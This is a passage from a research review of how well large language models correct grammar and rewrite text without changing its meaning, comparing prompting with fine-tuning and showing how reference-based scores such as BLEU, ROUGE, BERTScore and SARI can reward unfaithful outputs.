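| Minimal edits, examples and error list | 66.5 | 41.3 | 59.3 |
| The same, 15 sentences per request | 69.8 | 39.6 | 60.5 |

With the plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 made about 51 edits that matched the references and 38 that did not, for every 100 edits in the references. With the minimal-edit instruction, it made 31 matching edits and 13 others. The instruction removed two thirds of the excess edits but also two fifths of the matching ones, so F0.5 barely changed.

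Even with the plain prompt, the model made fewer edits than the human correctors (89 against 100), although a single edit can cover several words. Its problem was where it edited. Some of the mismatch may also come from the scoring, because when a model fixes an error differently from the reference, the fix counts as both an excess edit and a miss.

### What each addition to the prompt did

The minimal-edit instruction helped the other six models more, raising their F0.5 by 1.1 to 10.9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from 50.4 to 54.2, as its precision rose from 49.6% to 65.6% and its recall fell from 53.8% to 31.9%.

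The eight examples restored some of the lost recall for six of the seven models, and most models gained another 1.3 to 3.0 points of F0.5. Some of the examples are error-free sentences returned unchanged, which may help a model recognise when to make no edits.

The error list was less useful. It names each type of error that ERRANT recognises, such as a wrong preposition or a missing comma, and gives a short illustration of each. Adding it to the examples raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but lowered those of the other five models. GPT-5.4 was among those five, although Karpo and Chernodub put it in the strongest group and conclude that the list helps only the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 gained only half a point, which could be chance because the researchers ran each test once.

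Most of the models edited more cautiously when they received sentences in batches. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time, 43% in batches of 15 and 51% in batches of 120. Its precision rose from 59.0% to 64.9% over that range, while its recall fell from 52.5% to 37.8%.

A corrector that makes too few edits is of little use. When given 120 sentences per request, Qwen3-8B left 81% of sentences unchanged. About two thirds of the sentences in this set contain an error, according to Staruch and colleagues, so the model must have left at least 70% of the faulty sentences unchanged.

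Karpo and Chernodub suggest that a longer input spreads the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs the words of the input against one another, so that it corrects only the clearest errors. They did not test this, and the results for two of their models don't fit it well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited slightly more with larger batches, and it improved partly because it found more errors. Gemini 3 Flash edited about as much at every batch size. Given these two results, the paper's claim that batching systematically reduces editing is too broad.

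### The best prompt and the best fine-tuned model

With enough work on the prompt, a prompted model can nearly match the best fine-tuned one. Staruch and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, on two sets of learners' texts, finishing with sentences that need no correction. Their result was the best for any single model on the BEA-2019 test set. This table compares it with prompted models on the same set, in percent:

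| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, zero-shot (2023) | 32.1 | 70.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot (2024) | 47.4 | 64.6 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain zero-shot prompt | 53.3 | about 74 | 56.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, examples, error list and batches of 15 | 74.1 | 68.2 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, best prompt, also in batches of 15 | 82.3 | about 66 | 78.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuned | 82.3 | 67.0 | 78.7 |

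(The two approximate recalls follow from the precision and F0.5 that Karpo and Chernodub report.)

The unrounded F0.5 scores of the last two rows are 78.32 and 78.70. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by 22 points without any change to its weights, so it was already able to make minimal edits when it overcorrected under the plain prompt.

However, the best prompt is very different from what an ordinary user would type. Claude Opus 4.6, guided by a researcher, repeatedly rewrote the prompt for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash and kept only changes that raised F0.5 on the development set. It tried about a hundred candidate prompts per model. The final prompt includes five worked examples, a warning that "Every unnecessary edit is a mistake", a list of what to fix and instructions on which missing commas to add.

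Fitting a prompt to thousands of human corrections is somewhat like fine-tuning, even though the weights stay the same. Some of the improvement may come from matching the correctors' habits, such as how they use commas. The same prompt worked badly with Qwen3-8B, cutting its recall to 6.8%. On CoNLL-2014, another test set of learners' essays, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.1 with the prompt, while the best fine-tuned model scored 70.3.

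Fine-tuning still has a clear advantage over a basic prompt. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models both ways on the BEA-2019 development set. GPT-4o scored 45.9 zero-shot and 66.0 after fine-tuning, and Llama 3.3 went from 48.3 to 64.2. But when Katinskaia and Yangarber fine-tuned GPT-3.5, its score on the BEA-2019 test set fell from 50.0 to 42.2, and it left many sentences uncorrected.

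### Texts with few errors

Precision also depends on how many errors a text contains. If a model fixes every error but also makes ten needless edits per page, the needless edits are a third of its edits on a page with twenty errors and two thirds on a page with five.

Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, tested small open-weight models on three kinds of text. Each prompt had four examples. Without the voting method that the paper proposes as a remedy, precision was as follows, in percent:

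| Test set | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEB-G: web text with few errors | 29.4 | 19.8 | 36.0 |
| BEA-2019: mostly learners' essays | 58.4 | 52.3 | 54.8 |
| JFLEG: fluency corrections allowed | 72.5 | 65.6 | 76.7 |

On the web text, four in five of Llama's edits had no match in the reference. That count includes stray remarks such as "Okay, this is the corrected sentence", which Goto and colleagues also treat as overcorrection. But the text of a competent writer who asks for a grammar check is closer to the text in the first row than to that in the others, so scores on learners' essays probably understate how much of the editing such a writer would find unnecessary.

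A habit of rephrasing can help a model on JFLEG, a test that rewards fluency. Staruch and colleagues list a 2023 result in which prompted GPT-4 scored 65.0 on GLEU, an overlap-based metric for grammar correction. The human references averaged 62.4 when scored the same way, and the fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B also scored 62.4. GPT-4 therefore outscored the human correctors, but this is little evidence of whether it would leave a correct sentence alone.

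### When the reference is at fault

Some excess edits are corrections that the human corrector missed. Staruch and colleagues found this by accident when they asked Llama 3.1 70B to repair the spacing in human-corrected sentences and change nothing else. The model also changed words or punctuation in 284 sentences, 6.5% of the BEA-2019 development set. The researchers checked these sentences and judged 81% of the changes necessary. One reference, for example, still contained "and and". At least 5% of the references therefore contain an error, and a model that corrects one of these errors loses precision.

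References can also involve guesswork. One training example in Karpo and Chernodub's prompts begins with Alison putting on her coat and ends with a trip to "his parents house". The human correction changes this to "her parents' house". That is probably what the learner meant, but if Alison was visiting her boyfriend's family, the correction changed a fact. A model that added only the missing apostrophe would have kept the learner's claim but lost points against this reference.

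In other cases, the reference and the model's correction are both fine. Labib and colleagues examined 1,730 corrections by their fine-tuned GPT-4o that differed from the reference. Two LLM judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, compared each correction with the reference, and two people decided the cases where the judges disagreed. In the final verdicts, the model's correction was better than the reference in 36% of cases, equally good in 38% and worse in 26%. By this count, about three quarters of the corrections that a reference-based score would penalise were at least as good as the reference.

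That figure needs some care. The LLM judges preferred the model's version in nearly half of the cases they agreed on, while the people preferred it in only about 13% of theirs and called most of them a tie. The people saw only the disputed cases, so the two groups' results are not directly comparable. The model had also been fine-tuned for minimal edits. A model with a plain prompt makes more and probably looser edits, and a smaller share of them could be acceptable.

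The BEA-2019 scores suggest that the references are too narrow. The development set has one reference per sentence, while the test set has several, and the scorer uses whichever fits the output best. Fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B beat prompted Claude Opus 4.6 by 67.2 to 60.5 on the development set, but only by 77.4 to 75.1 on the test set. The gap would shrink like this if many of the prompted model's "errors" were corrections that another person might have made. However, the two sets also contain different texts, and Staruch and colleagues had amended some of the development references, so these differences may also have affected the gap.

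### Do the excess edits change the meaning?

The best evidence comes from studies with human raters, and most of it is old. *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* (Östling, Gillholm and colleagues, 2023) compared corrections of 192 Swedish sentences written by language learners. The corrections came from GPT-3 with two examples in its prompt, a set of hand-written rules, and a translation model trained to repair artificially damaged text. Two people also rewrote the sentences to sound native, one staying close to the original and the other free to change as much as necessary.

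| Corrected by | Meaning kept or slightly changed | Moderately changed | Substantially changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | 159 | 11 | 13 |
| Translation model | 157 | 19 | 13 |
| GPT-3, two-shot | 162 | 14 | 14 |
| Person, staying close | 187 | 3 | 1 |
| Person, rewriting freely | 186 | 5 | 0 |

(The rater put the few remaining sentences in a category called "other".)

GPT-3 changed the wording far more than the other two systems but changed the meaning about as often. The person who rewrote freely rarely changed the meaning. Heavy editing and changing the meaning are therefore separate problems. All three systems preserved meaning much less well than the people did, partly because the people worked from versions whose correctors had seen the whole text. Of the 28 sentences where GPT-3 changed the meaning moderately or substantially, 8 could not be interpreted without that context.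 A single rater scored the full set.

*Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?* (2023) reports a lower failure rate for GPT-3.5. People accepted a correction if it had no grammatical errors and kept the meaning, even if it made unnecessary changes. They accepted 92.4% of 500 grammar corrections zero-shot and 94.6% few-shot. The failures also include uncorrected errors, so at most 7.6% and 5.4% of the corrections changed the meaning.

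Other studies separate the two faults in their rating scales. In *On the (In)Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Chinese Text Correction* (2023), raters judged whether a correction was free of typos, whether it kept the meaning and whether the edits were necessary. One example replaces a word for "day" with a more natural one and fails only the test of necessity. *An Analysis of Language Frequency and Error Correction for Esperanto* (2024) rates a grammatical correction as "acceptable" even if it changes the meaning.

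The more recent studies provide less evidence about changes in meaning. Karpo and Chernodub used no human raters, so it is unclear how many of the edits their prompts removed had changed the meaning. Labib and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's score for "meaning retention" from 54.8 to 70.6, but their metric compares the output with a reference, so it can penalise a different correction with the same meaning.

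Meaning may also drift more outside English. Katinskaia and Yangarber compared numerical representations of each sentence's meaning before and after zero-shot GPT-3.5 corrected it. English sentences stayed close to their sources, while those in Czech, German, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian often moved further away. Swedish sentences also stayed close, perhaps only because the model left many of their errors uncorrected.

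## Why can reference-based scores miss a changed meaning?

Reference-based scores measure how closely an output resembles a human reference. Most do this by counting shared words, which is an unreliable way to compare meaning. An output that drops a "not" can still match the reference almost perfectly, while a faithful rewrite may share few words with it. The scores were meant for quick comparisons between systems and can work well for that.

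### How the scores work

BLEU dates from 2002. Human ratings of machine translations could take months, so Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed an "automated understudy" for human judges. BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, it calculates a precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can be matched only once, so repeating a correct word earns nothing. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty (BP):

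BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The penalty is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is exp(1 − reference length / output length), so a model can't score well by producing only a few safe words. Researchers usually add up the counts over the whole test set before calculating the precisions.

*ROUGE* (2004) introduces a family of scores for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the output and the reference share. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. The rest of the calculation is the same for both:

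- precision = shared words / words in the output
- recall = shared words / words in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, tried to give credit for synonyms. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", they point out, BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that depends on the words around it. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text:

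- recall = average, over the words in the reference, of the highest similarity to any word in the output
- precision = average, over the words in the output, of the highest similarity to any word in the reference

The F1 combines precision and recall as before. Raw scores fall in a narrow, high range, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version, (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences.

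BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore normally ignore the source. SARI, a standard score for simplification, includes it. It sorts n-grams into those that the output added to the source, kept from it or deleted from it, does the same for the reference, and checks how well the two agree. As Shu and colleagues describe it:

SARI = (F1 for additions + F1 for kept n-grams + F1 for deletions) / 3

This is averaged over n-gram lengths, usually one to four. Some versions use only precision for deletions.

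GLEU adapts BLEU to correction by changing the precision:

pₙ = (n-grams shared with the reference − n-grams kept from the source that the reference changed) / n-grams in the output

Updated-ROUGE is simply ROUGE-L applied to the sentences that changed.

| Score | What raises it | Uses the source? |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word sequences found in the reference | No |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words shared with the reference | No |
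| ROUGE-L | Words shared in the same order | No |
| BERTScore | Words similar to those in the reference | No |
| SARI | The same additions, deletions and kept words as the reference | Yes |
| GLEU | Sequences found in the reference, with a penalty for source wording that should have changed | Yes |
| Updated-ROUGE | Words shared in the same order, in changed sentences | Only to find those sentences |

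### A missing "no"

Suppose a model has to simplify the sentence "The trial found no evidence that the drug alleviates pain in adults." The reference is "The trial found no evidence the drug reduces pain in adults." Here are three possible outputs:

- A: "The trial found evidence the drug reduces pain in adults."
- B: "In adults, the study did not show that the drug eases pain."
- C: "The trial found no evidence the drug reduces pain in adults, although many patients reported sleeping better."

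Only B is faithful. A reverses the finding and C invents a benefit.

| Output | Faithful? | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| B | Yes | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0 |
| C | No | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Both unfaithful outputs beat the faithful one on every score. All ten words of A are in the reference, which has eleven, so precision is 1 and recall is 10/11. B has twelve words and shares only six with the reference: "in", "adults", "the" (twice), "drug" and "pain". Only four of them are in the same order as in the reference, which lowers ROUGE-L further. B's BLEU is zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. (Researchers who score single sentences usually smooth the counts to avoid such zeros.)

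C has a recall of 1.0 because it contains the whole reference. Its six extra words lower only the precision, to 11/17, so a paper that reports only ROUGE recall would give C a perfect score despite the invented benefit. The F1 falls, but it would fall by the same amount if the six extra words were true and in the source.

BERTScore should score B more fairly, since "study" is close to "trial" and "eases" to "reduces". It probably helps less with A. Every word in A still has an almost identical match in the reference, and the missing "no" affects only one of the eleven similarities that make up recall. Removing "no" also shifts the vectors of the neighbouring words, which should lower the score a little more. An optional setting gives rare words more weight, but because "no" is common, this could make its loss affect the score even less.

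Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore performed better than older metrics on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs designed to make paraphrase detection hard. They also note that BLEU only mildly penalises changing "A because B" to "B because A", especially if A and B are long. The swap reverses cause and effect but leaves most short word sequences unchanged.

### Does it help to include the source?

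SARI and GLEU include the source, but the reference still decides which changes count as correct. This is how SARI scores the three outputs if it uses only single words:

| Output | Additions | Kept words | Deletions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| B | 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The ranking is the same as before. A made the right replacement ("reduces" for "alleviates") and two right deletions, so wrongly deleting "no" lowers its score only slightly. B gets no credit for its additions ("study", "did", "not", "show" and "eases") because the reference adds none of them, even though "not" keeps B faithful. GLEU even penalises B for keeping "that", which the reference drops.

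SARI can also give the same score to opposite failures. Suppose the reference keeps half of the source's n-grams and replaces the rest. A model that copies the source has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 for kept n-grams, which gives an F1 of 0.67. It gets zero for additions and deletions, so its SARI averages out to 22 out of 100. A model that writes something completely unrelated deletes all of the source's n-grams, including the half that the reference keeps. It gets 0.67 for deletions and zero for the rest, so its SARI is also 22.

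Something similar may have happened in the RewriteLM results. These are zero-shot scores on OpenRewriteEval, except for the last row, which is a fine-tuned model. The last two columns compare the outputs with their sources, and the other scores are out of 100:

| Model | SARI | GLEU | Updated-ROUGE | Output follows from source | Source follows from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 28.2 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
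| LLaMA 65B | 28.0 | 2.1 | 21.4 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| PaLM 2-S, pretraining only | 28.6 | 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| ChatGPT | 40.0 | 8.5 | 37.8 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| PaLM 2-S, fine-tuned on rewriting | 40.9 | 9.6 | 39.4 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

PaLM and LLaMA have almost the same SARI, but their entailment scores are 0.25 and 0.83. According to the classifier, most of LLaMA's outputs follow from their sources and most of PaLM's do not. Anyone choosing between the models by SARI would still slightly prefer PaLM. Both low SARI scores are warranted, because LLaMA isn't a good rewriter either. Its outputs were more than four times as long as the sources. But the SARI scores don't show that the two models fail in different ways.

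GLEU and Updated-ROUGE do both score LLaMA much higher than the other model, so this pair does not show that all reference-based scores miss drift. But the same two scores rank PaLM 2-S below PaLM, even though PaLM 2-S has much higher entailment scores. Length may explain its lower GLEU score, because GLEU is a kind of precision and PaLM 2-S wrote outputs almost six times as long as the sources.

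Among the better models, the fine-tuned one beats ChatGPT on all three reference-based scores, but it loses more of the source when measured by entailment. The human experts rated the two equal for preserving content, so the fine-tuned model's higher reference-based scores don't mean it keeps the meaning better.

SARI and GLEU can also rank the same outputs differently. On JFLEG, the test of fluency corrections, the fine-tuned PaLM 2-S had a SARI of 57.0 and the version with reinforcement learning had 55.0, while leaving every sentence unchanged scored 26.7. On GLEU, the unchanged sentences scored 40.5, about the same as the fine-tuned model (40.4) and well above the version with reinforcement learning (22.9).

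### Comparisons with human ratings

Researchers can check a score by comparing it with people's ratings of meaning. For rewriting, the agreement is mostly poor, and one of the better results is misleading.

Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018), in *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, used 70 sentences from Wikipedia. Three native English speakers rated how well each simplification preserved the meaning, from 1 to 5. The researchers first ranked six simplification systems, all from before large language models, together with a dummy system that copied its input. None of these outputs split a sentence in two. Then they added versions by people who had split the sentences by hand. The table shows how well each score's ranking matched the raters' ranking for meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none and −1 is the exact reverse:

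| Score | Without sentence splitting | With human splits added |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| BLEU, eight references | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| SARI, eight references | −0.86 | −0.72 |
| Similarity to the source in spelling | 0.86 | 0.51 |

The perfect 1.00 is weaker support for BLEU than it looks, because the last row did almost as well without any reference. That row is the number of edits between source and output, with the sign reversed. The systems of 2018 tended to damage the meaning when they edited, so those that changed less preserved it better. Their outputs also stayed closer to the references, so they got higher BLEU scores. Sulem and colleagues suspect that BLEU mostly measures how conservative a system is.

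The human splits broke the pattern because they changed the sentences without changing the meaning much. Raters gave the splits 4.70 for meaning and the copied input 5.00. With eight references, their BLEU scores were 73.0 and 94.6. The second column of the table has some weaknesses, since it covers only twelve sets of outputs and five of these are the four people's splits and their average. But the gap between the two BLEU scores is clear without any correlation.

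SARI's numbers are negative, which means that systems with a higher SARI preserved the meaning worse. SARI rewards changes that match the references, so it favours systems that edit more, and those systems changed the meaning most.

Sulem and colleagues also ran a fairer test of BLEU, using the human splits as references and scoring six systems that specialise in splitting. At the sentence level, the correlation with the meaning ratings was 0.43 for BLEU, 0.66 for the plain edit count and −0.11 for SARI.

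The study's main finding may matter more for today's models than for the 2018 systems it tested. A capable prompted model can reword a sentence heavily and keep its meaning, as GPT-4 often did in Wu and Arase's study. Such a model is more like the human splitters than the 2018 systems in this respect, so BLEU would tend to underrate it.

Researchers still use BLEU as evidence of fidelity. In *Translate or Simplify First*, Dahan, Toledano and colleagues (2026) had seven language models translate and simplify sentences between English and French with different zero-shot prompts. They read high BLEU scores as a sign that the meaning survived, although Sulem is a co-author. On one test set, GPT-4o mini scored 70.1 on BLEU and 39.2 on SARI when prompted to do both steps at once. When prompted to translate first and then simplify, it scored 58.8 on BLEU and 43.9 on SARI, so which prompt looks better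 depends on the score used. Google Translate produced most of the target-language references, which may favour outputs that read like a direct translation. The study also includes human ratings of meaning, which are a sounder basis for claiming that the meaning survived.

#### Twenty-two metrics and two easy tests

In *MeaningBERT*, Beauchemin, Saggion and Khoury (2023) compared 21 existing metrics and a new one of their own on 1,355 English sentences paired with simplifications, which people had rated from 0 to 100 for how well they preserved the meaning. They also ran two tests that need no human ratings: two identical sentences should score 100, and a sentence paired with random words should score 0.

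| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Identical pairs scored at least 99 | Unrelated pairs scored at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARI | 0.08 | 100% | 69% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.17 | 100% | 95% |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 100% | 95% |
| BLEU | 0.20 | 100% | 71% |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.43 | 100% | 0% |

The overlap-based metrics, including BLEU, had correlations with preserved meaning of about 0.2 or less. BLEU was no better a guide to preserved meaning than the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which reached 0.21. That formula uses counts such as words per sentence to estimate how hard a text is to read, and it doesn't compare two texts.

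The dataset pairs each simplification with its source, not with a separate human reference. The correlations therefore show how well similarity to the source tracks whether the meaning is preserved. The scores could do worse with a reference, because differences between the reference and the source would add noise.

BERTScore had a higher correlation but failed the second test every time. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that language models find connections between unrelated texts. A simpler explanation could be that raw BERTScores, which are high even for random pairs, are high here for the same reason. A user who forgets this could mistake a raw score of 0.85 for a sign of close agreement.

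The two tests are also much easier than the real problem, because in most cases of drift the two texts are neither identical nor unrelated. ROUGE-1 scores identical sentences at 1 and unrelated ones close to 0, but it also gives 0.95 to output A, which reverses the finding.

MeaningBERT, the new metric, passed both tests and had a correlation of 0.93 with human ratings. But its training included identical and unrelated pairs like those in the tests, and when it was trained without them, the correlation was only 0.25. A later paper, *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), reports correlations with and without such easy pairs in the test data. BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.94 when they were included. If MeaningBERT's test data also contained them, its 0.93 is weak evidence that it can detect subtle changes in meaning.

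The later study used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, prompted zero-shot, to simplify 297 passages from French-language insurance forms used in Quebec. Five law students rated how well each simplification kept the legal meaning. BERTScore was higher than the human rating for 82% of the simplifications in the test set. One likely reason is that BERTScore is built to treat synonyms as similar, even when the law distinguishes between them. In Quebec law, a "vehicle" can be moved by human force but an "automobile" cannot, so swapping these words could extend an insurance clause to bicycles.

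However, the 82% is not a rate of missed errors. The researchers put all scores on the same ten-point scale, which favours metrics with a high baseline. The law students often disagreed with each other, and this version of BERTScore used an English model.

### Scores that rise or stay flat

If a reference is faulty, a model can lose points for correcting an error, as in grammar correction, or gain points for repeating one. For instance, if RewriteLM's text about food groups were the reference, a model would gain points for wrongly adding the fruits group.

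Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, reports a case of this kind from outside rewriting. The task was to advise students who want to study abroad. Hosen fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on 2,274 conversations generated by Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model. The original and fine-tuned models then answered the same 50 questions, with more Gemini answers as references. These are the results, with ROUGE-L and rescaled BERTScore on a scale from 0 to 1:

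| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 5.71 | 9.05 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.194 | 0.213 |
| BERTScore | 0.098 | 0.161 |
| Answers preferred by an LLM judge | 23 | 9 |
| Factual errors confirmed on four checked questions | 0 | 4 |

All three reference-based scores went up while the answers became less reliable. The fine-tuned model generated the claim that international students in Australia become eligible for Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months. They are generally not eligible and need private cover for their visa. One of the training answers contained nearly the same mistake, with twelve months instead of six. Hosen had 40 training answers checked and found an error in 28% to 40% of them, depending on how strictly one counts.

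The count of four errors to none overstates the difference. Hosen looked for errors mainly where the LLM judge had flagged a difference in accuracy, and in 16 of those 18 cases the judge preferred the original model. Nobody checked every answer, so the original model may have made errors elsewhere. But the judge also preferred the original model overall across the 50 questions. The results show how a higher score can go with worse answers when the references are unreliable, but not how often that happens with human references.

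A score can also barely change when the text changes a lot. For a stress test in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026), researchers trained a small Qwen2.5 model to base its answers more closely on the documents it was given. The training changed 89.9% of the model's 948 test answers. On average, the old and new versions of an answer shared only 59% of their distinct words. Yet the share of expected short answers that the model gave went from 0.299 to 0.297, ROUGE-L from 0.219 to 0.225, and the average number of citations from 1.05 to 1.04. The scores changed similarly little for a larger version of the model.

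These averages stayed flat despite a large change in wording. Nobody rated the answers for meaning, so we don't know whether that changed too. The new answers may have been better supported by the documents, worse supported or just differently phrased. Ding and colleagues make the same reservation and don't claim that the training worked. Their test shows only that flat scores are not evidence that the text stayed the same.

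### What reference-based scores are good for

A standard defence of reference-based scores is to use several references. This makes a good paraphrase less likely to score too low, but it does not lower the score of an output that is one word away from a reference and means the opposite. If the drug example had a second reference, "In adults, the study did not show that the drug relieves pain", the ROUGE-1 of output B would rise from 0.52 to 0.92. Output A would keep its 0.95 because it could still be matched with the first reference.

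The study by Sulem and colleagues shows the limits of adding references. Even with eight, BLEU scored copied sentences far higher than sentences that people had carefully split. The references contained mostly word substitutions and no sentence splits, so adding more of the same kind could not help much.

The second defence is that these scores are meant for averages over whole systems, not for single sentences. This works well in translation. Zhang and colleagues report that in a 2018 competition, the correlation between BLEU scores for entire translation systems and human ratings was between 0.95 and 0.995 in 12 of 14 language directions. The exceptions were the two directions between English and Turkish, with 0.66 and 0.83. Each correlation covers only 5 to 16 systems, but these results are still much better than any in the rewriting studies, apart from the result without sentence splitting.

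Part of the difference is that copying the source doesn't earn a high BLEU score in translation. A French source shares few words with an English reference, so a system must translate much of the text correctly to score well. In rewriting, the source and the reference often have most of their words in common, so a system can score well by returning the source unchanged.

Averaging also reduces random scoring errors but not systematic ones. If one system paraphrases more freely than another, it will score lower on most sentences, however large the test set. The same bias gave GPT-3's news summaries lower scores than readers thought they deserved. Rare but serious mistakes by a system barely lower its average. If a model matches the reference perfectly in 99 sentences and drops a "no" in the hundredth, its average ROUGE-1 falls from 1 to 0.9995.

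The third and strongest defence of reference-based scores is that they are useful alongside other checks. The surveys that Dahan and colleagues cite recommend combining several measures of simplification because no single one covers everything. Shu and colleagues likewise warn against reading their metrics one at a time, and report entailment scores along with SARI and GLEU. Combining them makes sense because checks against the source give high scores to models that copy it, as some of the small models in *Simplify-This* did, while SARI gives a copy a low score whenever the human reference differs substantially from the source.

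## What do summarisation and grounding benchmarks show?

A low reference-based score doesn't mean that a summary has changed the source's meaning. In 2022, readers preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of a fine-tuned model that scored far higher. Grounding benchmarks check the model's output against a source document instead of a reference. On one strict benchmark, even the best model of late 2025 failed about a quarter of the tasks, but mistakes by the LLM judges probably account for much of that. These benchmarks largely miss omissions, which matter more in a paraphrase than in a summary.

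### Good summaries with low scores

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems. The first was an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, prompted zero-shot to summarise an article in a given number of sentences. The second was BRIO, one of the best fine-tuned summarisers of the time, with one version trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles and another on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The third was T0, an instruction-tuned model whose training data included both collections.

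The researchers chose 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles from the spring of 2022, so that the models could not have seen them in training. Three readers per article picked the best and worst summaries, with ties allowed. The researchers did not define quality and simply asked which summaries the readers would like to see when browsing the web. These are the percentages of articles for which a majority chose each system:

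| System | Best, CNN | Worst, CNN | Best, BBC | Worst, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 58 | 9 | 57 | 15 |
| BRIO, fine-tuned | 36 | 24 | 20 | 56 |
| T0, instruction-tuned | 8 | 67 | 30 | 29 |

GPT-3 won clearly on both, although all three readers agreed on it for fewer than 30% of the articles.

The researchers then calculated reference-based scores on 500 older articles from each of four collections. They added PEGASUS, another fine-tuned model, whose summaries the readers had not seen. Here are the scores for two of the collections:

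| System | ROUGE-L, CNN | BERTScore, CNN | ROUGE-L, XSum | BERTScore, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 31.4 | 0.864 | 41.0 | 0.901 |
| PEGASUS | 28.2 | 0.858 | 39.6 | 0.901 |
| T0 | 28.5 | 0.859 | 35.8 | 0.896 |
| GPT-3 | 24.7 | 0.858 | 20.6 | 0.869 |

Researchers had generally trusted ROUGE when the gap between two systems was 5 points or more. On XSum, BRIO scored 20 points higher than GPT-3, yet readers of BBC articles picked BRIO's summary as the worst more often than any other. GPT-3 scored even lower than earlier studies had reported for copying an article's first three sentences.

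On the CNN articles, GPT-3 tied with PEGASUS on BERTScore and narrowly beat it on METEOR, another overlap-based metric. Goyal and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the results when they write that BRIO and PEGASUS beat GPT-3 on all the reference-based metrics.

The results for T0 suggest why GPT-3 scored so low. T0 beat GPT-3 on ROUGE-L in the three collections it had trained on, but scored 21.4 to GPT-3's 22.2 on the fourth, Newsroom, which it had not trained on. A model trained on a collection learns the usual style of its reference summaries, and matching that style raises its ROUGE score.

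One weakness of this comparison is that the readers and the automatic scores covered different articles. Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning*, closed that gap. They took 100 of the CNN articles that Goyal and colleagues had scored automatically, and three people rated each summary from 1 to 5:

| System | Consistent with the article | Relevance | Coherence | Fluency | ROUGE-L |
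|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 4.73 | 4.65 | 4.85 | 4.97 | 22.1 |
| BRIO | 4.65 | 4.48 | 4.57 | 4.88 | 28.2 |
| T0 | 4.47 | 3.68 | 4.15 | 4.78 | 26.6 |

GPT-3 came first on every human rating and last on ROUGE-L. Its lead over BRIO was smallest on consistency with the article, the rating most relevant to meaning drift, at 0.08 compared with 0.28 for coherence. By these ratings, GPT-3 was about as faithful as BRIO despite a much lower ROUGE score, so readers of CNN articles probably preferred it mainly for reasons other than faithfulness.

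### What fine-tuning on bad summaries teaches

Faithfulness mattered more for the BBC articles. When readers picked BRIO's summary as the worst, their main reason was often that it contained misleading or incorrect information.

The likely cause is that XSum uses the first sentence of each BBC article as the reference summary for the rest. The opening sentence of a news story often contains details that appear nowhere else in the story. A model trained to produce such sentences from the remaining text also learns to add details that the text does not contain. Goyal and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2021 that found factual errors in the output of models trained on XSum.

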